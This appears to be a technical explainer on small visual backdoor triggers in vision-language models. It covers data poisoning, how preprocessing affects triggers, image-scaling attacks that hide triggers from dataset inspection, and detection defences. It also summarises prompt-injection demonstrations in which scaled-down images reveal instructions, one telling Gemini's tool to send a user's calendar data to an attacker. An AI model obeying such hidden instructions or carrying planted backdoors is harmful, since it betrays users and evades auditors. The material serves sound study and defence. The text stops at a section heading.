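# Small visual triggers for backdoors in vision-language models

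## What is a visual backdoor trigger, and how does it differ from an adversarial patch?

A visual backdoor trigger is a pattern in an image that activates a response someone planted in a machine-learning model beforehand. The pattern may be a coloured square in one corner, a faint texture across the whole picture or an ordinary object such as a sticky note. The model works normally on images without the pattern, so everyday use and ordinary testing don't reveal the backdoor.

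Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text as input and respond in text. They caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about a scene. According to *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026), fine-tuning a large VLM (training it further for a particular use) takes hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours, so many organisations rely on outside providers and public downloads. Whoever supplies the data or the model could then plant a backdoor in the model.

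### How an image becomes an answer

Many backdoor experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Suppose a user gives it a street photograph and asks what the sign means. The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, which can blur a small pattern, and rescales the pixel values.

The result goes to the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. This encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). It divides the image into 14 × 14-pixel squares, called ViT patches, and turns each one into a vector. Each edge of the image fits 336 / 14 = 24 patches, which gives the 24 × 24 = 576 visual features that *Imp* (2024), a paper on small VLMs for phones, reports for LLaVA-1.5.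 The vectors then pass through 24 layers, and in each layer every vector can take in information from the others.

Next comes the projector, a small network that maps each vector into the space the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix; LLaVA-1.5 has two layers. Its outputs are the visual tokens. They join the word vectors of the user's question and enter the language model, Vicuna, whose smaller version has 32 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Vicuna writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. With *x* for the image, *q* for the question and *y* for an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the answer is

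$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)$$

Every token depends on the tokens before it, so a trigger that changes the first words of an answer tends to change the rest as well.

Training has two stages. The first adjusts only the projector, and the second adjusts both the projector and the language model, while the encoder usually stays frozen. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, describes most of the language model as frozen in the second stage too, but Liu and colleagues write that LLaVA optimises all of it. The difference matters because poisoned training data can plant a response only in the parts that training changes.

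### The two conditions, and how to measure them

A backdoor is a planted response that appears when a trigger is present and stays absent otherwise. Tran and Nguyen write this as two conditions on a model *f*, where τ is the trigger and *G*(*x*, τ) is the image with the trigger added:

$$f(x, q) = s, \qquad f(G(x, \tau), q) = s^{*}$$

Here *s* is the normal answer and *s*\* is the planted answer, or an answer that contains the planted text. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, since a model that failed on ordinary images would not pass acceptance testing. For classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) add in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the trigger should be sufficient for the planted label but not necessary. If the planted label is "speed limit 50", the model must still give that label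 to real speed limit 50 signs without the trigger.

An attacker can plant more kinds of response in a VLM than in a classifier, because a VLM's output is free text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, sorts the planted responses into five kinds. The model may refuse to answer, answer properly but append a phrase chosen by the attacker, ignore its safety rules (a jailbreak), call one thing by the name of another, or describe every triggered image as if it were one particular other image.

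The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the planted response. Papers do not always calculate it from the same total. Barni and colleagues report it as a share of one class, so poisoning 30 per cent of the images of one handwritten digit means poisoning about 3 per cent of the full ten-digit training set.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted response. For a classifier, that is the share of triggered images given the target label. For generated text, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count exact matches of the planted text in *TrojVLM*, an early attack on VLMs. Exact matching doesn't work when the planted response has no fixed text. In Tran and Nguyen's attack, for example, the triggered model gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask, and that answer changes with the picture.

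An ASR means little without a baseline. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) also measured how often a wrong trigger set off the response, which should never happen with a precise backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* gives the rate with and without the trigger. The comparison is essential for jailbreaks, because the original LLaVA-1.5, which had no backdoor, already scored 35.6 per cent on the benchmark's jailbreak measure.

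Clean utility, the model's ordinary task performance on images without the trigger, is also easy to misread. In *BackdoorVLM*, poisoned fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's captioning score from 106.1 to about 126 and lowered its score on visual questions from 76.7 to about 75. Neither change is strong evidence of the backdoor's effect, because the baseline is the model before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone changes the style of the answers, which can affect the captioning score. A fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the poison.

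### Where the weakness comes from

An adversarial patch can look much like a trigger. It is an image region that someone has optimised to mislead a model, and it works on models in which nobody has planted anything. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a round sticker that caused image classifiers to report a toaster. They searched for the patch *p* that makes the target label ŷ as probable as possible on average:

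$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

*A* is the operation that puts the patch on image *x* at place *l* after a transformation *t*, such as a rotation or a change of size. Averaging over all three makes one sticker work on many scenes. In the published demonstration, a standard classifier identified a photographed banana with 97 per cent confidence. When the sticker was on the table beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. The researchers also tested a picture of a real toaster as a control, and it was much less effective than the optimised patch. They believe the patch works because a classifier has to output a single label and the patch is more salient to it than any real object.

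An adversarial attacker looks for a pattern that an existing model mishandles, while a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and then gets the model to respond to it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoored neural networks under that name, describes adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". Researchers have used eyeglasses for both kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier adversarial glasses needed a special design for each wearer. Their own trigger was a pair of shop-bought glasses, and the poisoned face recogniser identified anyone who wore them as the target person.

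A practical test is to show the same pattern to a comparable model known to be clean. Gu and colleagues did so with a yellow square on traffic signs. An honestly trained detector's accuracy fell from 90.0 per cent on clean signs to 82.0 per cent on signs with the square, while the poisoned detector's fell from 86.4 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The square presumably caused the smaller drop by hiding part of the sign, but the much larger drop almost certainly came from the poisoned training.

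The distinction is less clear when the attacker also optimises the trigger. VL-Trojan, one of the attacks that *BackdoorVLM* surveys, optimises its triggers and then poisons the training data with them. Such a trigger may already push a clean model some way towards the attacker's chosen output, with the poisoned training adding the rest of the effect. To separate the two contributions, one has to measure the trigger's effect on the model both before and after poisoning.

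The literature also draws the line in different places. Tran and Nguyen list AnyDoor among the VLM backdoors, although it is a test-time attack that does not change the model's weights. *BackdoorVLM* treats universal perturbations (one set of pixel changes that works on many images) as closer to adversarial attacks and excludes them from its tests. If attacks are classified by where the weakness comes from, AnyDoor belongs with adversarial patches.

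### What triggers look like

A patch trigger stays within a small region of the image. The name has nothing to do with ViT patches, and a patch trigger may cover part of one or several of them. A micro-pattern trigger consists of very few pixels, or of pixel changes too slight to notice, and it may be local or spread over the whole image. Six forms recur:

- A pasted square overwrites a small region with a fixed pattern, such as the 20-by-20-pixel one that Lyu and colleagues used.
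- A blended image is a second picture mixed into the first: Chen and colleagues compute α*k* + (1 − α)*x*, where *k* is the added picture (a Hello Kitty cartoon, in one case) and α is its share of the mixture.
- Sinusoidal stripes are a gentle wave of lighter and darker columns, which Barni and colleagues add to the pixel values.
- Warping, the method of *WaNet* (2021), bends the image slightly and smoothly, so that the content stays and only its geometry shifts.
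- Sample-specific noise is a faint pattern that a program computes anew for each image, so that two triggered images need not share the same pixel changes.
- A frequency change alters some components of the image's frequency spectrum, which spreads a slight difference over all the pixels.

Physical objects, such as the glasses, can also serve as triggers. An attacker needs a trigger that people overlook but the network still detects. Barni and colleagues found that a faint brightness ramp worked on handwritten digits, which sit on a dark, even background, but got lost in the texture of traffic-sign photographs. They therefore used stripes on the traffic signs, though these often had to be stronger at test time than in training. The networks in *WaNet* at first learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so a model may be responding to something other than the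 trigger a paper names. Trigger size also matters, as *BackdoorVLM* found blended images far more reliable than small squares at a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent.

### Who could plant one

The weakest attacker can only supply training data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to raise the attack success rate on a face recogniser above 90 per cent. Someone comparing those images with their labels could in principle have noticed the mismatch. Barni and colleagues avoided this mismatch by adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. They report that this required a larger share of altered images.

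An attacker who controls training can also change the training objective, which *BackdoorVLM* splits into an error on clean examples and an error on poisoned ones. An attacker who only supplies data has to accept the error measure and weighting the victim uses. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the objective to keep the rest of a caption sensible once the planted text is in it. They assumed access to all the training data. Lyu (2025) explains in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* that VLOOD, a later attack from the same group, does not need the original data. That suits an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it and passes it on.

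The third route is to alter the released weights directly, with little or no training. Gu and colleagues already considered a dishonest trainer who sets parameters by hand, and they warned that attackers could substitute models in public collections. *BackdoorVLM* has no separate category for this route and classifies attacks only as data-level or training-level. The difference matters a lot to a tester, who can search a poisoned dataset but has only the weights to examine if a downloaded model was altered directly.

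### From BadNets to vision-language models

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The poisoned networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean digits than an unpoisoned one, and they failed to give the planted label for at most 0.09 per cent of triggered digits. This was an easy case because that corner is always dark in the clean images, which made a single bright pixel there unmistakable.

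The attack also worked on traffic signs, which were a harder task. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. They then retrained part of a poisoned network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and the backdoor survived in weakened form. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 per cent for a network that had never been poisoned.

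For some years, backdoor attacks mostly targeted classifiers. According to Lyu and colleagues, they then spread to CLIP, where the aim was still a wrong label, and to older captioning systems, where a planted sentence replaced the whole caption. Lyu and colleagues attacked BLIP-2, a VLM that connects its encoder to its language model through an adaptor called a Q-Former, and trained only the adaptor. Given an image with the trigger, the model still described the picture but included a planted word, sentence or web address. They call this the first backdoor attack on VLMs that generate text from images, though that is uncertain because VL-Trojan and ImgTrojan appeared in the same year. By November 2025, *BackdoorVLM* listed ten representative attacks on VLMs, of which three combine a trigger in the image with one in the text and seven use only an image trigger.

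## What do resizing, normalisation and compression do to a small pattern?

A trigger can activate a backdoor only if enough of it remains in the vision encoder's input. Software first decodes the image file, resizes the picture, often pads or crops it, rounds the pixel values to whole numbers and normalises them. Resizing usually has the largest effect on a small pattern. Depending on the resizing method, a single bright pixel can keep its full brightness, fade to almost nothing or disappear.

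### Resizing as a weighted average

Each pixel of a resized image is a weighted average of pixels in the original. The common imaging libraries resize horizontally first and then vertically, so Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the operation for one colour channel as a product of matrices:

$$D = L\,S\,R$$

*S* is the original, with *m* rows and *n* columns, and *D* is the resized image, with *m*′ rows and *n*′ columns. *L* mixes the rows and *R* mixes the columns. Their weights depend only on the resizing method and the two image sizes. Because the operation is linear, a trigger that adds Δ to the original changes the resized image by

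$$L(S + \Delta)R - LSR = L\,\Delta\,R$$

The picture underneath therefore does not affect how much of an added pattern remains, at least until rounding. A pasted square replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so Δ differs for each picture, but the same formula still gives how much of Δ remains.

Resizing methods differ in which source pixels receive weight. Let β be the reduction factor, which is 6 if 2016 pixels become 336. Let σ be the kernel width, meaning the number of source pixels in each direction that contribute to one output pixel. The contributing windows sit β pixels apart. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. With *h* for horizontal and *v* for vertical, Quiring and colleagues give an upper bound on the share *r* of source pixels that count:

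$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

The kernel widths come from the source code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow's image module. At a reduction factor of 6, these widths imply the following.

| Method | Kernel width | Source pixels with weight | How the weight falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | at most 1 in 36 | all on one pixel |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 2 | at most 4 in 36 | declines in a straight line from the centre |
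| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 4 | at most 16 in 36 | highest near the centre, slightly negative further out |
| Area | 6 | all | equal |
| Bilinear (Pillow) | 12 | all, with overlapping windows | declines in a straight line from the centre |
| Bicubic (Pillow) | 24 | all, with overlapping windows | highest near the centre, slightly negative further out |

When Pillow shrinks an image, it widens its kernel in proportion to the reduction factor, which is called antialiasing. Its nearest-neighbour method doesn't do this and copies single pixels instead.

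Knowing the framework isn't enough to tell which row of the table applies. Quiring and colleagues pair PyTorch with Pillow, whose bilinear kernel adapts its width. But *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that the PyTorch code for the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators, uses fixed-width bilinear resizing. Both can be right because a PyTorch program may resize with Pillow or with PyTorch's own functions. A tester therefore has to record the resizing function and its options as well as the word "bilinear".

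### From 2016 pixels to 336

Suppose a tester pastes a 30-pixel square into a photograph of 2016 by 2016 pixels, and the software reduces the photograph to 336 by 336. The square becomes 30 / 6 = 5 pixels wide. It still covers the same share of the picture, but with 25 pixels instead of 900. Under area scaling, each output pixel is the average of a 6 × 6 block, so the square stays sharp only if its edges line up with the blocks. If it starts three pixels into a block horizontally, it becomes four full-strength columns with a half-strength column on each side.

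A single white pixel on a black background does much worse. Area scaling averages it over a 36-pixel block, which reduces its brightness from 255 to 255 / 36, or about 7. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block, so it keeps the white pixel at full strength if it copies that one and otherwise removes it. The one-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues planted in a digit classifier would therefore be a poor choice for large photographs.

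Downscaling can turn a fine regular pattern into a solid colour. When a checkerboard of single black and white pixels is shrunk by a factor of 6, area scaling averages each 6 × 6 block. Every block contains 18 pixels of each colour, so the whole board becomes mid-grey. Nearest-neighbour scaling instead copies every sixth pixel. Those pixels all have the same colour, so the board becomes solid black or solid white. With a factor of 5, the pixels copied by nearest-neighbour scaling would alternate in colour, and the checkerboard would reappear at the smaller size.

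This effect, in which a pattern too fine for the smaller image appears as a coarser one, is called aliasing. For example, nearest-neighbour scaling can turn stripes that repeat every 7 pixels in the original into stripes that repeat every 7 pixels in the *resized* image, which corresponds to 42 pixels of the original. The stripes keep their full contrast, whereas area scaling produces the same coarse stripes at a sixth of the contrast.

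Random noise shrinks because neighbouring errors cancel. If each pixel carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels, an average over 36 pixels has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 0.67$$

Nearest-neighbour scaling leaves the noise at 4, a bilinear kernel that averages the four central pixels reduces it to 2, and Pillow's wider bilinear kernel reduces it to about 0.44. But a uniform brightening of 4 levels over a broad region stays at 4 levels under every method in the table.

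Several trigger forms from the previous section therefore survive to very different degrees. Blended pictures and wide stripes vary slowly from pixel to pixel and lose little. Sample-specific noise can lose most of its strength if it varies from one pixel to the next. Warping shrinks with the picture, so a displacement of 3 pixels in the original becomes half a pixel.

### Normalisation, rounding and JPEG

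Normalisation comes last and removes nothing. For each colour channel, the software subtracts a fixed mean μ and divides by a fixed spread *s*:

$$z = \frac{x/255 - \mu}{s}$$

Anyone who knows μ and *s* can compute *x* back from *z*. CLIP uses values of *s* between about 0.26 and 0.28, so a change of 4 levels in the resized image becomes 4 / (255 × 0.27), or about 0.06. The full range from black to white is now about 3.7 units wide, so the change is 1.6 per cent of the range both before and after normalisation. Many VLMs then store the numbers in a 16-bit format, which rounds them. Even in bfloat16, one of the coarser formats, the steps near the top of the range are about 0.008, or roughly half a brightness level.

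Many resizing functions round pixel values to 8 bits, which loses information because only whole numbers from 0 to 255 are allowed. If area scaling averages 36 source pixels into one, a change of 16 levels in one source pixel becomes 16 / 36 = 0.44 levels, which rounds to zero on a flat background. A 0.44-level change spread over a broad region is harder to erase. In a textured region, the values before rounding have varied fractional parts, so adding 0.44 raises about 44 per cent of the pixels by one level. The average change stays close to 0.44, and a network that pools information over many pixels could in principle still detect it.

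JPEG compression discards fine detail deliberately. An encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores colour at half the resolution and divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, which range from the block's average to its finest detail, and rounds each coefficient *C* to a multiple of a step size *Q*:

$$\hat{C} = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{C}{Q}\right)$$

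In the widely used standard table for brightness, at quality 75, the step is 8 for the average and 50 for the finest detail. The coefficient for the average is 8 times the average, so a trigger that brightens a whole block by 3 levels raises the coefficient by 24, or exactly three steps, and the change survives intact. A one-pixel checkerboard that moves each pixel up or down by the same 3 levels puts most of its energy into the finest coefficient. The change there is about 20, less than half a step, so on a flat background the pattern disappears. On a textured background the result is less predictable, because the picture's own detail may already put the coefficient near a rounding boundary.

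The effect of compression depends on whether it happens before or after resizing. If a user uploads a 2016-pixel JPEG, the compression has mostly removed detail so fine that area scaling would have averaged it away anyway. If someone resizes training pictures to 336 pixels and then saves them as JPEGs, the compression removes detail that the vision encoder would otherwise have received.

Differences in resizing and compression can be large enough to change what a network computes. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* found that small variations in resizing altered the features behind FID, and that a generator's score could improve greatly when only the JPEG compression of its stored images changed. Although the paper does not study backdoors, it gives testers a reason to process triggered and clean images in exactly the same way before comparing them, because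 otherwise part of any measured difference may come from the file format.

### Padding, cropping and tiles

Few photographs are square, and software can fit them to a square input in several ways. Take a photograph 2016 pixels wide and 1512 high, with a 30-pixel square in the top left corner:

- Stretching reduces the width by 6 and the height by 4.5, so the trigger becomes a rectangle 5 pixels wide and about 6.7 high.
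- Padding first adds plain bars above and below to make a 2016-pixel square. The trigger then shrinks to 5 by 5 pixels, and it sits 42 pixels below the top edge instead of in the corner.
- Cropping, as in CLIP's released code, reduces the shorter side to 336 pixels and keeps the central square. The picture is 448 pixels wide at that point, so the crop cuts 56 pixels from each side, equivalent to 252 pixels of the original. The trigger is gone.

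A backdoor learned under one of these methods may not activate under another, because the trigger's shape and position have changed. The photograph's proportions can also matter. At least one published attack on the vision encoder works less well on tall, narrow images.

Some VLMs divide a large picture into tiles and encode each one separately, often together with a small version of the whole picture. If the software reduces the 2016-pixel square photograph to 672 pixels and cuts it into four tiles of 336, each side shrinks by a factor of only 3. The 30-pixel square is then 10 pixels wide in its tile, and the noise from the earlier example falls to 1.3 levels instead of 0.67. Tiling therefore tends to help small triggers survive. However, a trigger on the line between two tiles is split between them, and a system that later drops some visual tokens to save computation may discard the ones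 that contain the trigger.

### How resizing can hide a trigger

The gaps between kernel windows create a security problem. With nearest-neighbour scaling at a factor of 6, about 113,000 of the photograph's 4.06 million pixels determine the entire resized image. In an image-scaling attack, someone changes only those pixels to control what the model receives, while the other 97 per cent keep the original looking much as it did. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the model.

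Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced these attacks in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) and used them to make cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify pictures, even though the services did not disclose their resizing settings.

Quiring and colleagues then traced the weakness to the kernel widths. They hid one ImageNet picture inside another and showed the results to 36 people. Participants missed most of the pictures hidden for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the reduction factor exceeded 5, but always noticed those hidden for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attacker can still force the desired output from Pillow in most cases, but has to change so many pixels that the manipulation is obvious. CLIP's released code resizes with Pillow's bicubic method, so systems that use it unmodified have some protection.

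Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the same weakness to hide a backdoor trigger. They enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, to 256 pixels so that the software would have to shrink them by a factor of 8. Their trigger, a black square in the lower left corner, appeared only after the images were shrunk. When they poisoned 5 per cent of the training data, the ASR was almost perfect. Hiding the trigger didn't lower the ASR, whether they did so only in the test images or in the training images as well.

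The second case is more worrying for anyone who checks a dataset by eye, because they would not see the square in the full-size files, yet the model would train on it. An attacker could later use the visible version of the trigger on a real object, without any scaling trick.

The concealment was imperfect. A small, high-contrast square left some odd noise at that spot, though Quiring and Rieck expected a quick inspection to miss it. Changes spread thinly over the whole picture were harder to see. In a related experiment, they mixed a faint copy of one picture into many training images, and the hidden version was not noticeable even on closer inspection. That experiment used no trigger because the goal was to get one particular unaltered picture misclassified.

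These results all come from a small image classifier and enlarged pictures. The success rates don't transfer to VLMs, which learn triggers under different conditions. The hiding should transfer wherever the software resizes images with a narrow kernel, because it happens before any model runs. An auditor can counter it by inspecting training images at the size the model receives.

### Prevention and detection

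Area scaling gives every source pixel equal weight, so it skips none. To change an output pixel by 100 levels at a factor of 6, an attacker has to change the average of a 6 × 6 block by 100 levels, which is plainly visible. Quiring and colleagues list three drawbacks: area scaling is slower than methods that skip pixels, its equal weights can blur useful detail, and traces of an attempted attack remain in the output. In their tests, the traces were too weak to produce the attacker's chosen class, though the classifier did not always recover the correct one.

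They therefore also proposed a filter that repairs the vulnerable pixels before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method would use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out other vulnerable pixels. An attacker would have to alter about half of the surrounding window to control a median. The filter works with any resizing method, but its running time grows with the square of the reduction factor.

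For a suspect dataset, detecting an attack may matter more than preventing it. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines three detection tests. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The second applies a filter that brings out isolated dark pixels. The third counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, where changes on a regular grid produce extra peaks. Together the tests were 99.9 per cent accurate when Kim and colleagues knew the attack method and 99.8 per cent accurate when they did not. In these attacks, though, resizing changed the entire picture.

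Small triggers are much harder to detect. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) hid a black square of 225 pixels in images that the software reduced to 224 by 224. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, the methods from *Decamouflage* scored between 49.5 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Most of the picture was unchanged, so the square had little effect on comparisons over the whole image.

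In their own best method, the defender uses the two known image sizes to calculate where the extra peaks must appear in the spectrum. It reached an accuracy of 89.8 per cent, with false alarms on about 1 per cent of clean images. Accuracy overstates how many attacked images it caught, because half of the test images were clean and it classified nearly all of those correctly. It must have caught about 81 per cent of the attacked ones. By the same calculation, the best method that compares small regions of the image, with an accuracy of 76.4 per cent, caught only a little over half.

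Accuracy also depended on the type of trigger, rising to 93.0 per cent for a somewhat larger black circle and falling to 78.8 per cent for a multicoloured square. An attacker who knew about the peak test could weaken the peaks, which cut the test's accuracy from 87 to 48.5 per cent, while the hidden triggers worked as often as before. Quiring, Müller and Rieck recommend using detection together with prevention, and their results suggest relying mainly on prevention for small triggers.

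### Hidden instructions in VLM systems

Recent work on VLMs uses resizing for prompt injection instead. The attacker hides written instructions in an image, hoping the model will read and follow them. The attack doesn't require a backdoor, so any model that can read text in images is a possible target. These experiments are still useful because they show what happens to hidden patterns in commercial systems.

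In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but scaling it down revealed an instruction to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and its configuration approved every action without asking the user. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, among others.

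Trail of Bits first had to identify each system's resizing method. It used test images such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, on which different methods leave different marks. Testers can use such images to find out how a closed system's resizing would change a trigger. The post shows that the attack is possible on these products, but it gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from it how reliable the attack is. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, to show users the image the model receives, and to require confirmation before sensitive actions.

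In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tested an automated version against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program repeatedly adjusted an image according to the model's replies, and it succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another. The trials used 20 images. The abstract instead gives a success rate of 84.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for a non-adaptive attack, but the results section contains no data for that comparison.

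There is also reason to doubt that resizing caused the effect. The paper reports no control in which the same images reached the model without being shrunk. Success rates varied only from 86 to 92 per cent across resizing methods, although each method weights different pixels and Trail of Bits needed a separate approach for each. The images were also less subtle than the paper claims. The average distortion works out at roughly 18 to 22 levels per pixel, which many viewers would notice on a smooth background. *Chameleon* is better evidence that repeated queries can find images that mislead Gemini than that those images work because of scaling.

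Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, did vary the size. They generated textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, whose coarse structure spelled out an instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the model failed to report the text at 512 pixels and did report it after a reduction. Over 300 images and four commercial models, the average success rate fell steeply as the reduced image got larger:

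| Size after reduction | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

This attack rarely worked at the input size of LLaVA-1.5. But the researchers had chosen their training images by success at 64 pixels, so images designed for a larger size might still work.

They also placed the images on web pages that AI agents had to use. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.7 per cent of cases, up from 37.3 per cent with the baseline images, but it took a harmful action in only 4.0 per cent, up from 2.3. GPT-4o's harmful actions rose from 1.7 to 3.7 per cent. With 300 cases, these increases amount to five more harmful actions for Gemini and six more for GPT-4o.

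In a separate test on 100 images, area scaling had almost no effect on the attack. The success rate was 68 per cent without a defence, 67 per cent with area scaling and 69 per cent when the researchers added JPEG compression at quality 75. This fits the arithmetic above, because averaging suppresses the isolated pixels that an image-scaling attack depends on but preserves the broad light and dark shapes that carry Zhao and colleagues' message. A backdoor trigger made of broad, faint shapes would presumably survive too.

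A consistency check called ScaleGuard did help. It compares the text a model reads in an image at 512 pixels with the text it reads in nine smaller versions. The check cut the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent and rejected none of 70 clean images. An attack adapted to evade ScaleGuard succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time with the check in place and 42.5 per cent without it. The model has to read every image ten times. Because ScaleGuard compares only text, it would probably miss a trigger that contains no words.

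### When researchers add the trigger

Backdoor researchers often add the trigger to an image that is already at the model's input size. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) measures how the model responds to an intact trigger, but not whether a trigger in a full-size upload would survive preprocessing.

Papers differ in whether the trigger had to survive resizing. Gu and colleagues' one-pixel trigger did not, because the network read the digit images at their original size. Quiring and Rieck defined their black square in the 32-pixel input, and Quiring, Müller and Rieck scaled each picture to 224 pixels before adding the trigger. In both cases, the scaling attack then worked backwards from that small image to a large one designed to reproduce the trigger intact when scaled down. Tests with real objects are stricter, because the Post-it note on Gu and colleagues' stop sign and the glasses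 in Chen and colleagues' face recognition tests had to survive being photographed and all the later processing.

A trigger's stated size can mislead for the same reason. A 20-by-20-pixel square, the size Lyu and colleagues used, covers 400 pixels when added to an image already resized to 336 pixels. If the square is added to a 2016-pixel photograph before resizing, it shrinks to about 3.3 pixels across and covers about 11 pixels. If a paper doesn't make clear which step came first, its preprocessing code usually will. To test the effect on a model, one can add the pattern before resizing in one run and after resizing in another, then compare the attack success rates.

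## How does a small pattern change the tokens of a vision transformer?

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector, called a token, by multiplying the patch's pixel values by a matrix of learned weights. Because this step is linear, a tester can calculate exactly how far a trigger shifts the token. The trigger's effect in later layers is harder to predict because those layers mix the tokens, so a change in a few can affect all the others.

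### From pixels to vectors

In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, a ViT patch has 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, which makes 588 numbers. Let *x*ᵢ be the list of these numbers for patch *i*. The encoder multiplies the list by a matrix *E* with 1024 rows and 588 columns, then adds a vector *p*ᵢ that depends only on the patch's position in the image:

$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

If a trigger changes the pixel values by *d*ᵢ, the vector shifts by

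$$\Delta z_i = \left[E(x_i + d_i) + p_i\right] - \left[E x_i + p_i\right] = E d_i$$

A pattern added to the pixels shifts a patch's input token by the same amount in every image and at every place on the grid, as long as it falls on the same pixels *within* the ViT patch. This is because the contributions of the picture and the position cancel when the original token is subtracted from the changed one. The shift differs if a pixel is already too bright or too dark to change by the full amount.

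With a pasted square, *d*ᵢ differs from image to image. But if a pasted pattern *t* fills a whole ViT patch, the resulting token is *Et* + *p*ᵢ in every triggered image. This constant vector is presumably easier for the model to learn than a slight shift added to varying content.

Each row of *E* is a filter with one weight per pixel value. The encoder computes one number of the vector by multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding up the results. A change therefore has a large effect only if it resembles the filter. For example, a simplified filter for one colour could have a weight of +1 in the left half of the ViT patch and −1 in the right half. The four changes below all have the same size by the usual measure, a Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of 28.

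| Change to the ViT patch | Effect on the filter's output |
|---|---|
| Every pixel 2 levels brighter | 0 |
| Left half 2 levels brighter, right half 2 levels darker | 392 |
| One-pixel checkerboard, 2 levels up or down | 0 |
| One pixel in the left half 28 levels brighter | 28 |

The real encoder has 1024 filters, and some of them will respond to the changes that this one misses. To get the size of the whole shift, one can split *E* into pixel patterns *v*ₖ at right angles to one another, each with its own gain σₖ (the singular value decomposition):

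$$\lVert E d \rVert^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 \,(v_k \cdot d)^2$$

A trigger that resembles a high-gain pattern shifts the vector a lot, while an equally strong one made of low-gain patterns hardly moves it. Filters learned from photographs tend to respond more strongly to edges and gradual changes in brightness than to pixel-level noise, so the smoother of two equally strong triggers will usually shift the vector more.

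A small shift can still activate a backdoor, because poisoned training can make later layers sensitive to it. The formula is exact only up to the first layer. CLIP's encoder rescales every vector before that layer, so the same shift has less effect where the picture already produces a vector with widely spread values.

### Where the pattern falls on the grid

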